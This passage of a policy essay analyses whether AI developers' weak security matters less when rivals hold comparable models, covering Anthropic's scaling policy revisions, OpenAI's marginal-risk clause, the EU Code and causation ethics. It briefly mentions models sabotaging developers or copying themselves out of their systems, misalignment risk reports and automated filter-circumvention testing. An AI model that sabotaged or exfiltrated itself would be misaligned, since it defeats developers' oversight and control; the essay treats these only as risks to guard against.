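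The price of security determines how easily the group moves from one state to the other. At 10 units, one developer that became secure at a small loss would give the rest a reason to follow, while at 18 units, one that became careless would give the rest a reason to give up security. Williams and colleagues warn of this "race to the bottom", in which one company's defection leads the others to lower their safeguards so that they aren't at a competitive disadvantage. Competition makes a collapse more likely than the table shows, because a careful developer also loses customers to faster rivals.

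Most companies probably care less about public harm than about their own money. The next table keeps the price at 12 units and varies how much of the harm to the public a developer counts as its own loss.

| Share of the harm it counts | Its loss if all are careless | Its cost if all are careful | Would it be careful if its rivals were? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67 | 12 | Yes |
| 30% | 20 | 12 | No |
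| 10% | 7 | 12 | No |

A developer that counts all the harm will be careful if it is assured that its rivals will be too. One that counts only 30% of the harm is in a prisoner's dilemma. It would prefer everyone to be careful rather than no one, but it does better by being careless whatever the others do, so it might welcome a law that bound them all. A developer that counts only 10% would oppose such a law because it would rather accept the risk than pay for the security. How much a careful company can achieve depends largely on which of these developers its rivals resemble.

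### Karnofsky's case for judging a company by total risk

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the safety policy Anthropic published in February 2026, thinks too many rivals don't want to be more careful. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, so he has a large financial interest in the company.

Karnofsky explained his reasoning in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He says some other developers do not believe in the risks, and some may accept them for a chance at enormous success. If Anthropic dropped out, such companies would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. People who object to working at a leading AI company often assume instead that all the companies would like to slow down and are rushing only to keep up with one another. Karnofsky agrees that rushing would be wrong in that case,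 much as littering is wrong because everyone would be better off if nobody did it.

He expects that even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, progress would slow only a little, because others would take over the investment and much of the talent. He also rejects the idea that he should act as he would want everyone like him to act, because his choice has very little connection with the choices of people who want to race.

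Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, applies this view to security. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would protect its weights from state-backed thieves once its models reached certain capabilities, which its leaders thought could happen within two years. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or adopting security so strict that it would slow the company about as much. Less careful companies would carry on in either case. So he wants to judge Anthropic's conduct by whether it reduces risk worldwide rather than by whether it keeps the risk from its own models low. Anthropic gave a similar reason for changing the policy, citing a "collective action problem".

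He also considers whether a pause would serve as a warning. He thinks a developer may spend years in a "grey zone" where it can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. A pause then would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He adds that a company near the front of a race is better placed to propose that everyone stop. He does not rule out a pause in other circumstances.

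In the leak model, Karnofsky treats the rivals' risks as fixed. If four others each have a 20% chance of leaking, perfect security at Anthropic lowers the overall chance of a leak by 8 percentage points. That may not justify years of delay, especially if the delay lets companies with worse security take the lead.

Karnofsky's argument doesn't justify ordinary carelessness, however. Installing a security update doesn't take years or give a competitor the lead. He worries that Anthropic focused so much on guarding weights that it may have neglected many small improvements that help against a wider range of attacks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the company kept the protections it already had and weakened only its promises about future ones. Someone who cites Karnofsky to dismiss an actual breach is using an argument about very burdensome precautions to excuse a failure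 to take easy ones.

### Whether one company's example changes the others

The obvious reply to Karnofsky is that one company's lapses can raise its rivals' risks, because companies copy one another. Suppose one developer lets its chance of leaking rise from 10% to 20% while four others stay at 20%. The chance that at least one of the five leaks rises from 63% to 67%. If the developer's example leads the others to relax from 20% to 25%, that chance reaches 75%. The developer's own carelessness adds about 4 points, and its influence adds about 7.5 more. Judging a company by its effect on total risk therefore requires counting its influence on other companies.

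There is some evidence that one developer can influence others' safety practices. Williams and Freund report that after Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, and that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. They now worry that companies which modelled their promises on Anthropic's will weaken them without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced when it weakened its own. This history doesn't show that rivals would also copy costly precautions, because a security programme costs much more to copy than a document.

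Karnofsky accepts that practices spread from one developer to others. He hopes other companies will match Anthropic's risk reports, and he says legislators find it easier to require practices that developers already follow. He disagrees with critics mainly about which practices spread. He expects companies to copy those that demand little of them, and he does not believe that any leading company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy. That seems right for rivals that give little weight to public harm. But if a rival would be careful when others were, his prediction could help make it careless.

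One reader of his post feared that if no company had to prove it had contained the risks before releasing a model, releasing without proof would become standard industry practice. Another answered that the new policy includes recommendations for the whole industry, so Anthropic can follow a lower standard while saying publicly that that standard is too low. The first replied that it is hard to preach veganism while eating meat, and also objected to dividing companies into cautious and incautious ones, arguing that a company that keeps pace with a reckless rival by taking the same risks is no longer cautious.

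Another objection is that a company's commitment to pause, if rivals believe it, might change what they do before the pause is needed. One reader compared this to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after a first strike may help nobody, but a country known to reason this way has lost its deterrent. The comparison works only if rivals fear the pause. Karnofsky thinks several would see it as an opportunity, in which case the commitment would not deter them.

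*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic's old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that abandoning it was right. But he still wants people to hold Anthropic accountable for breaking a promise. In his comments on Karnofsky's post, he says that Anthropic employees repeatedly told him the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what and who relied on it.

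Habryka describes one way such promises can do harm. He used to tell people that racing China made little sense if China would steal the winning model. Some disagreed because Anthropic had committed to security that would stop a state. He thinks they would have chosen different strategies if they had known that nobody could keep that commitment without drastic measures. In terms of the leak model, they assumed a risk close to zero for a developer whose real risk was much higher. On this point, Habryka's criticism supports Karnofsky's decision to make promises that the company can keep.

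Williams and Freund similarly prefer honesty to a commitment that the company would not honour, though they were at first mostly negative about the change and still regret the loss of a pause that could have been a credible warning. They add that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. This follows from Karnofsky's premises. He says that companies cannot reduce the risk to a low level without government, and if a company can't influence its rivals by example, a law is the main remaining way to influence them.

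### Two leaks in the same week

Even if we knew exactly how much harm each developer added, it would be unclear how to divide the blame. In the example with five developers, perfect security at any one of them lowers the chance of a leak by 8.2 percentage points. The five contributions add up to 41 points, but the total chance of a leak is 67%. The remaining 26 points are the chance that two or more models leak. In those cases, any one of the leaks would have been enough, so no single developer made a difference. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination.

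Suppose two developers, A and B, have identical models that nobody else has, and both models leak in the same week through ordinary negligence. Criminals use them to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. If either developer alone had been careful, the criminals would have used the other's model. If we count only the harm each leak added, neither leak mattered, even though the patients would have lived if neither model had leaked.

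Glover (1975) examined excuses such as "if I don't do it, someone else will" in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He observed that most people do not take this excuse very seriously, but that it is hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges actions wholly by their consequences.

Glover's best-known example concerns 100 bandits and 100 villagers, each of whom has a plate of 100 baked beans. One week, each bandit steals a different villager's plate. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but none of them could notice what any one bandit took. Glover's Principle of Divisibility holds each bandit responsible for his fraction of the total harm, even when the harm he does to each villager is too small to notice.

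That principle works well when each leak adds a little, for example by giving the model to a few more criminals. It works less well for A and B, because the first copy was enough to attack the hospital and the second added nothing. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, highlights Glover's distinction between two kinds of threshold. A discrimination threshold is the point below which nobody can notice a real effect, as with the beans. An absolute threshold separates one outcome from another, such as winning an election from losing it. The two leaks involve an absolute threshold, so the second resembles an extra vote for a candidate who has already won.

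The notes also describe a danger in accepting the excuse even where it is true. People would use it to justify all sorts of terrible behaviour, so those who believe it might have to keep it secret, which would be hard for an AI company that publishes its safety policy. Earlier notes from the same course, Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), include the objection that unfairness can be wrong even when it burdens nobody. If A saves money on security while its rivals pay for theirs, the rivals can complain about A's conduct whether or not A's leak made a difference.

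Derek Parfit (1984) gave a more direct answer in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes the victim worse off, because the other would have killed him anyway. Parfit calls it a mistake to consider only the effects of each act separately, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes no extra harm itself.

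Without a limit on who belongs to the set, this would make everyone guilty of every harm. Parfit limits it to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. A and B form such a group. A third developer that kept its model safe is not part of it, because the patients would have lived if only A and B had acted differently. On this view, A can't excuse itself by pointing to B, because the patients' families object to their joint carelessness.

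But Parfit also gives some support to Karnofsky. Another of the five mistakes is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Suppose four people are needed to rescue 100 trapped miners, and five are available. One of them could join the rescue and claim a quarter of the credit, or 25 lives. But if he could save ten other people by himself, he should do that instead, because the other four will rescue the miners without him. A developer choosing between security that can withstand state attackers and protecting its customers against many ordinary attacks should likewise ask how much each would add. Parfit's two lessons are compatible, because a developer can put its effort where it adds most while accepting that two careless developers cannot both escape blame for the harm they do together.

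He also warned against ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are high. If each part of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing disastrously, a world with enough reactors and parts will soon have run that risk a million times. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 63% by the leak formula. An engineer who ignored his own part because he thought one in a million was negligible would make the same error as a developer that ignores its small share of a large total risk.

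Consequentialists have a further reply. Kagan (2011) considers cases in which many people's acts together have bad results although no single act seems to matter. He argues that in many of them, each act has some chance of making the difference. When developer A decides how much to spend on security, it doesn't know whether developer B will leak its model. If each has an independent 20% chance of a leak that leads to an attack, perfect security at A lowers the chance of an attack from 36% to 20%. A's carelessness is therefore wrong because of its expected consequences, even if B turns out to have leaked as well.

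With only two developers, this reply solves most of the puzzle. Their separate contributions add up to 32 of the 36 points, and the other 4 are the cases in which both leak. With five developers, the separate contributions leave out 26 of the 67 points, and this gap grows as the developers become more careless. Counting only added harm is therefore least reliable in an industry where most companies have poor security, which is also where each company can most easily say that its own lapse made no difference.

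### Causation in law

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. This test gives an absurd result for A and B. Each shows that the other's leak would have led to the attack anyway, so the patients' families lose against both.

The American legal scholar Richard Wright defended an alternative in 1985, the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause of some harm if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. A's leak, the criminals' decision to attack and the hospital's weak defences form a sufficient set without B's leak. If we remove A's leak, the set is no longer sufficient, so A's leak was a cause. The same reasoning makes B's leak a cause.

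The test works this way if the criminals used both copies. If they downloaded only A's copy, B's leak played no part in what happened, so only A is a cause. Since the models are identical, investigators might never find out which copy the criminals used.

| Approach | The criminals used both copies | They used only A's copy |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause, if they would otherwise have used B's |
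| NESS test | Both are causes | Only A is a cause |
| Parfit's smallest group | Both did wrong | Both did wrong |
| Expected harm, judged beforehand | Both did wrong | Both did wrong |

The choice of legal test also affects the argument about free models. Suppose criminals attack a hospital with a model stolen from A when they could have downloaded a free equivalent. If they would certainly have used the free model instead, A's leak is not a cause of the attack under the but-for test. It is still a cause under the NESS test, because the free model played no part in the attack. Even under the but-for test, A has to show that these criminals would probably have used the free model, not just that they could have.

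### Whether a developer would have to pay

A developer can be a cause of harm without being legally liable for it. In a negligence claim, the injured person generally must also show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and could have foreseen this kind of harm. The thief's crime can make liability harder to establish, because courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate acts, although they may do so where the duty included guarding against such a crime.

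Williams and colleagues think the liability case against a company that weakens its safeguards to match a competitor may be particularly strong if it had introduced them after recognising a risk, since it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. The same reasoning could apply to a theft. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model dangerous, so if someone had stolen the weights and used them in an attack, the company could not easily have claimed that nobody expected misuse. It could still have argued that its security was reasonable.

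This could discourage companies from writing down what they know. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" under Anthropic's old policy to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite conclusion would have required a pause. The prospect of a lawsuit might add to that pressure. A rule under which failing to test also counted against the company would reduce it.

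Williams and colleagues compare harm to which several AI companies contribute with a case of asbestos exposure. A worker spends his career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can say that its own precautions would not have saved him, because exposure at the other four would still have made him ill. Courts in some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold each company liable. They think AI companies could face similar claims when several models contribute to one person's injury, for example when people use them to make sexual images of someone without consent. Williams and colleagues present this as a real risk in principle and do not attempt a full legal analysis.

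The legal test can also change how much security a selfish developer buys. In the earlier example, five developers each have a 20% chance of a leak. If courts award 100 units of damages whenever a leak does harm, a careless developer pays under the but-for test only when its model is the only one to leak. When its four rivals are also careless, this costs it 8 units on average, so it will not spend 12 units on security. If every developer whose model leaked counts as a cause and they divide the damages equally, its average cost rises to 13 units, and security becomes worth buying even if all its rivals remain careless.

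That margin is small, and it holds only if investigators can trace the leaks, the developers can pay and courts have jurisdiction over them. Damages for a catastrophe could exceed what any company owns. A developer in another country might ignore the judgment.

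## Safety rules that relax when comparable models exist

Courts judge a developer's security after someone has been hurt, but written rules can set the required level of security in advance. Several now require less when another company's model is better or less well protected. A European code exempts some models from its security requirements, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both reserved the right to loosen their safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. How far each rule supports the argument that lapses matter less when comparable models exist depends on which models count as comparable and what the developer may then stop doing.

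### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to show compliance. Commitment 6 of the Code's safety chapter, which covers theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that the public can download.

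The Code exempts a closed model only if it is "inferior" to a free one, although the argument behind the exemption would also cover a closed model that equals a free one. The Code does not define "inferior", and at least three readings are possible. The table applies them to two closed models, each worse than the free one at every task but one.

| Reading of "inferior" | Better only at translation | Better only at biology |
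|---|---|---|
| Worse on average | Exempt | Exempt |
| Worse at every task | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Worse at every dangerous task | Exempt | Not exempt |

The last reading fits the commitment's purpose best, because the safety chapter is about large-scale dangers, not commercial quality. An average can hide the ability a thief wants, such as skill at building exploits.

The developer makes the comparison, and the EU's AI Office can challenge it. The result depends on how thoroughly the developer tests each model's abilities, so a developer that wanted the exemption could test its own model less thoroughly than the free one. It would then be describing its model as inferior in the comparison while praising it in advertising, and that contradiction might attract the AI Office's attention.

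The rest of the Code still applies to an exempt model, so its developer must assess its risks, put safeguards on its use and report serious incidents. The Act's own duty of adequate protection has no such exemption. A developer also has to protect any better model on the same servers, so a leading company would save little by neglecting the security of an old one. The exemption mostly helps companies whose best model is worse than a freely available one, and few thieves would want to steal that model's weights.

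However, Commitment 6 also covers threats from a developer's own models. The Code's list of insider threats includes sabotage by models and attempts by a model to copy itself out of the developer's systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Code and Californian law, lists running models in sealed environments with restricted outgoing connections among its security measures. Developers still need such measures when a free equivalent of their model exists, as the Hugging Face breach showed. The Code's separate commitment on safety might require them for an exempt model, but it would be clearer to limit the exemption to measures against the theft of weights.

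OpenAI cites another rule in the Code that makes a more careful comparison. It lets a developer skip a six-monthly update of its report on a model if that model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model whose risks the developer has reason to consider acceptable. Commitment 6 sets no limit on how dangerous the published reference model can be, and a more capable free model exempts a larger number of closed models.

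### Anthropic's exception from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, matched safeguards to a model's capabilities and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. It allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, quote its example of a "clearly bad actor" whose recklessness would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and whom AI would help to stop. This exception is closer to self-defence than to the argument for discounting lapses, because a competitor with a similar model and poor security would not have been enough to justify it.

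The second version, in October 2024, set a much lower bar for relaxing safeguards. Anthropic might now reduce its own if a single other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" measures. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in urging the American government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, but in principle it made every commitment in the policy conditional.

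Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so it never had to argue that a rival met this test. The old versions started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors were careless. Version 3 starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

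| Anthropic's own commitments | Recommendations for the whole industry |
|---|---|
| Keep at least its existing protections once models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | RAND's SL4, which should stop standard operations by leading state agencies |
| Describe capabilities and monitoring once models could carry out high-stakes sabotage | A strong argument that the most capable models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely |
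| Pursue the goals in its safety roadmap once AI greatly speeds up AI research | |
| Publish regular Risk Reports | |

Another of Anthropic's commitments also depends on competitors, but it could tighten safeguards rather than relax them. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided that the cost is similar. This could spread a good filter quickly. It will do less to protect model weights, because companies keep the details of their security secret, so strong evidence that a rival's security is better is rare.

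The rewrite also dropped cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect hacking to cause a catastrophe. Six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which the policy's thresholds do not cover.

Later versions made smaller changes. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 followed in July. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the policy changes since the previous Risk Report under five headings: the thresholds for AI research and for new weapons, the dates that reports cover, redaction, and governance. None of these concerns competitors' models,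 so the February approach to those models probably remained in place through the summer. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, by November Anthropic was considering another update, this one to preserve human control over the development of its models.

Version 3 also had its first serious test that month. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based this judgment on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold alone. The 2025 policy would have required protection against theft by states for a model that crossed the equivalent threshold, whereas version 3 only requires Anthropic to pursue its roadmap goals.

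At the end of November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, partly to protect its weights better. It had also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The episode shows that a company can raise its security without a rule requiring it, but a six-week delay is far shorter than the years-long pause that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

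### What the Risk Reports have to admit

Version 3 requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must estimate both the overall risk and the marginal risk, and explain why Anthropic went ahead. If the overall risk is too high, the company must say so, even if it releases the model because its own contribution is small. When marginal risk is part of the reason for going ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

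The August 2026 report's main argument about misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue goals its developer did not intend, does not appear to depend on that excuse. The report makes eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company would probably catch serious misbehaviour. All eight concern absolute risk, and none relies on what competitors' models can do. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk is low. The claims do not cover weapons, so they do not show how much weight Anthropic gave to comparable models in that area.

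The report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons were off for part of the traffic from outside contractors who rated the models' answers. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* says the lapse involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later checked the exchanges and found 1,197 conversations that might be worrying. It reviewed by hand those that were not tests of its defences, and reported no clear case of significant help towards a weapon.

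Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic revised its February verdict and raised its estimate of the risk. It did so even though it could have pointed out that free models answer some of the same questions. Publishing such an embarrassing correction counts in favour of the company's reports. The correction also shows their main weakness, since the February report had assumed that a safeguard was on when it was off, and no reader could have known.

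### GovAI's assessment of version 3

Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. The first was to keep its promise and pause, which would have meant falling behind. The second was to keep the promise but use the exception in the footnote, which would have given Anthropic an incentive to call its added risk small even when it was not. The third was to drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, though they think it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely.

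They regret that a pause will no longer serve as a warning, because a document that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The February version guaranteed an outside review only if a model was extremely capable and Anthropic had redacted much of the report.

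They think the company could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it released any model above a certain capability. Neither would have been much of a burden.

They do welcome reports that cover models Anthropic uses only internally, because a model can be dangerous before its release. No other leading company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. The roadmap also replaced standards that the old policy named but never defined. The roadmap's goals are not binding, but outsiders can at least check whether Anthropic meets them.

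Anthropic has addressed some of the criticism since their assessment. Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewer. Anthropic also met several roadmap goals. It launched its long-shot security research projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, it completed an automated system for finding ways round its weapons filters. The system was meant to match everyone in Anthropic's public reward programme combined, and Anthropic itself judged the result.

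Other critics still object that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot show that the risks are under control. Nathan Calvin includes this in a list of complaints that thezvi relays. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including the delayed release of Mythos. Both lists can be accurate, because a company may behave well at its own expense while making fewer commitments that outsiders can hold it to.

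### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause of this kind, in a section titled "Marginal risk". The framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. At High, a model significantly increases existing dangers. At Critical, it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one area, such as hacking, on four conditions:

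1. It has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards.
2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It announces the change publicly.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

The second condition is the most demanding, because OpenAI has to consider the total risk of severe harm, not just its own share. But the framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so a change that helped gangs shut down a few more hospitals could still satisfy the condition.

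The fourth condition can require almost nothing. If the other developer has published its weights, any protection on OpenAI's own weights is more protective. The levels are also broad. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 Cyber model High and its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A much weaker rival model could have reached the High level months before GPT-5.6 Cyber appeared. Under the clause, OpenAI could still cite that weaker model as a reason to relax the safeguards on its stronger one, whereas the European exemption requires the free model to be better.

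OpenAI's accounts of the clause differ slightly. The framework covers a rival that develops or releases a dangerous model, but in the post that introduced the framework, OpenAI mentions only a rival that releases one. The difference matters because criminals can't switch to an unreleased model.

Comparable models can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. Before any release, its Safety Advisory Group considers whether the safeguards are sufficient, taking into account the baseline risk from other developers' models, among other factors. OpenAI doesn't have to announce anything publicly at this stage. If the group decides that modest safeguards are sufficient because dangerous models are already available, OpenAI doesn't have to describe this as lowering its requirements.

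The thresholds are harder to weaken than the safeguards attached to them. For biology, OpenAI measures how much a High model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, before the present generation of AI. Because this baseline is fixed, the release of many free models would not raise the threshold or take a model out of the High category, though OpenAI can still reduce the safeguards it requires at that level.

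Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from the same time, is more favourable. It argues that a promise to publish any change is probably better than silence, and suggests that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. But it questions whether OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival. It also notes that the ordinary standard is vague, because safeguards need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A company can relax such a standard without using any exception.

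OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the company's newest models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The 2025 text seems to have remained in use for now. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical under the existing framework and linked to the 2025 announcement, and in November OpenAI used the same levels to rate GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety reviews at each stage from training to release. These reviews add requirements, but they don't show whether OpenAI will keep the marginal-risk clause in the rewritten framework.

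OpenAI's legal compliance document has no equivalent clause. Under it, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May 2026, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious dangers. If OpenAI used the framework's exception, it would therefore also have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the compliance document.

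### Google DeepMind, Meta and California

Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends its security levels to the whole industry, but warns that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. This anticipated the division in Anthropic's version 3. The framework gives outsiders less to check than OpenAI's clause does, because it sets no test for when others have done too little.

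The thresholds in Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If other companies' models count in that comparison, two developers with identical dangerous models could each conclude that its own was not unique, which is the problem of overdetermination again. OpenAI took some of its criteria from Meta but specified that it would compare its models with a world without frontier AI.

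California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, also leaves other AI models out of the comparison. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore use the exclusion if the information is in a library book, but not if it is available only from a rival's free chatbot. A model can also materially contribute to harm that would have happened without it, so two developers' models could both meet this standard.

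The California law is weaker on theft. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a level of security they must meet. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, by which point it may be too late to warn anyone.

| Rule | What another developer or model must be like | What the developer may do |
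|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | So reckless that global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Past a threshold, or nearly, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No more careful than Anthropic, and not far behind | Keep its present safeguards and add no more |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High or Critical without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, on four conditions |
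| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not using similar measures | Possibly not follow its own recommendations |
| EU Code, 2025 | Better, and free to download | Skip the security commitment |
| California, 2025 | Irrelevant if it is an AI model | Nothing |

### Duties that shrink with distance from the frontier

A proposal from November 2026 would require open-weight developers near the frontier to do a great deal before publishing a model. The requirements would shrink the further a developer's models trailed the best ones, until little was required.

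Rules that relax when comparable models exist suit hacking better than biology, where defences take much longer to build. It is also hard to measure how far behind a model is. If full duties applied to models less than five months behind in hacking, whether they applied to GLM-5.3 would depend on who measured it. Amodei puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months.

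A more serious difficulty is that a model's distance behind the leading models can change even if the model doesn't. If a leading developer makes a sudden advance, everyone else falls further behind and faces looser rules, although their models are as dangerous as before. If the leading developers pause for safety reasons, the others catch up and face stricter rules. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would avoid both effects, and regulators could still consider the extra time for defence when they write the list.

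The proposal could also interact badly with the European exemption. A developer might publish a dangerous model under light duties because the model trailed the frontier. Every closed model inferior to that one would then lose the protection of Commitment 6.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) starts from the opposite premise to these exceptions, arguing that how each company builds powerful AI matters more because of the number of companies able to build it. The law he proposes would require risk assessments before training or internal use as well as before release, and would let regulators block a model whose risks they found unacceptable.

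### Who checks the comparison

None of the company clauses requires an outsider to confirm that a rival is less careful. This hardly matters when the rival's model is open-weight, because anyone can download and test it, as several groups did with GLM-5.3.

A closed rival is much harder to judge. OpenAI can send it dangerous requests and see whether it answers, but cannot see how the rival monitors accounts or guards its weights. The framework relies on "any public evidence" of those safeguards, which favours companies that describe their security well, even over companies whose security is better. Anthropic took eleven months to discover that one of its own filters was off, and a developer that can miss a failure in its own systems for that long is poorly placed to "rigorously confirm" what another company is doing.

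Amodei wants the law to place independent evaluators inside developers and give them access similar to an employee's. Evaluators at one company could check only its side of the comparison, so checking both sides would require giving the same evaluators access to both companies or having a government body collect the findings from each. The government institutes that already test models could compare capabilities, but they would need much wider access to compare security.

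### The reward for a small estimate

Safeguards cost money, so a developer that judges whether comparable models exist has a financial reason to conclude that they do. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which would be $200 million on $1 billion of computing. Under a rule that relaxes when comparable models exist, a developer could save that money by finding a comparable rival that does no such monitoring.

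A developer can also justify relaxing its safeguards by comparing itself with a single rival of its choice. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of leaking a dangerous model, then one becomes careless and its chance rises to 40%. If the other four relax their safeguards until their own chances reach 35%, each is still more protective than the careless one, as OpenAI's fourth condition requires.

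| Careful developers that have relaxed | Chance that at least one of the five leaks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 89% |

Applied honestly, OpenAI's second condition would stop the first developer, because that developer would add 11 percentage points to the overall risk. The last developer would add only 4 and could more plausibly claim that this is not a meaningful increase. A clause applied to one change at a time becomes easier to satisfy as more companies use it.

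Anthropic partly addresses this problem by requiring its board and the Trust to approve any reliance on marginal risk. Directors of a company preparing to go public have their own reasons to prefer a low estimate, but the rule at least makes named people responsible for it. Requiring the overall risk estimate beside the marginal one helps more, because readers can then add up the risks that each company has called small.

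### Whether relaxed safeguards come back

OpenAI's clause has no end date. The fourth condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so it would have to strengthen them again if the rival improved its own. The developer of a closed model might do that, but the developer of an open-weight model can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI could therefore keep a relaxation based on an open-weight model for as long as it wanted.

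In principle, the European exemption ends and Commitment 6 applies again if a developer trains an exempt model further and it overtakes the best free one. But the renewed security protects only the later model. A thief may have already copied the earlier version while it was unguarded, and could improve it in the same way.

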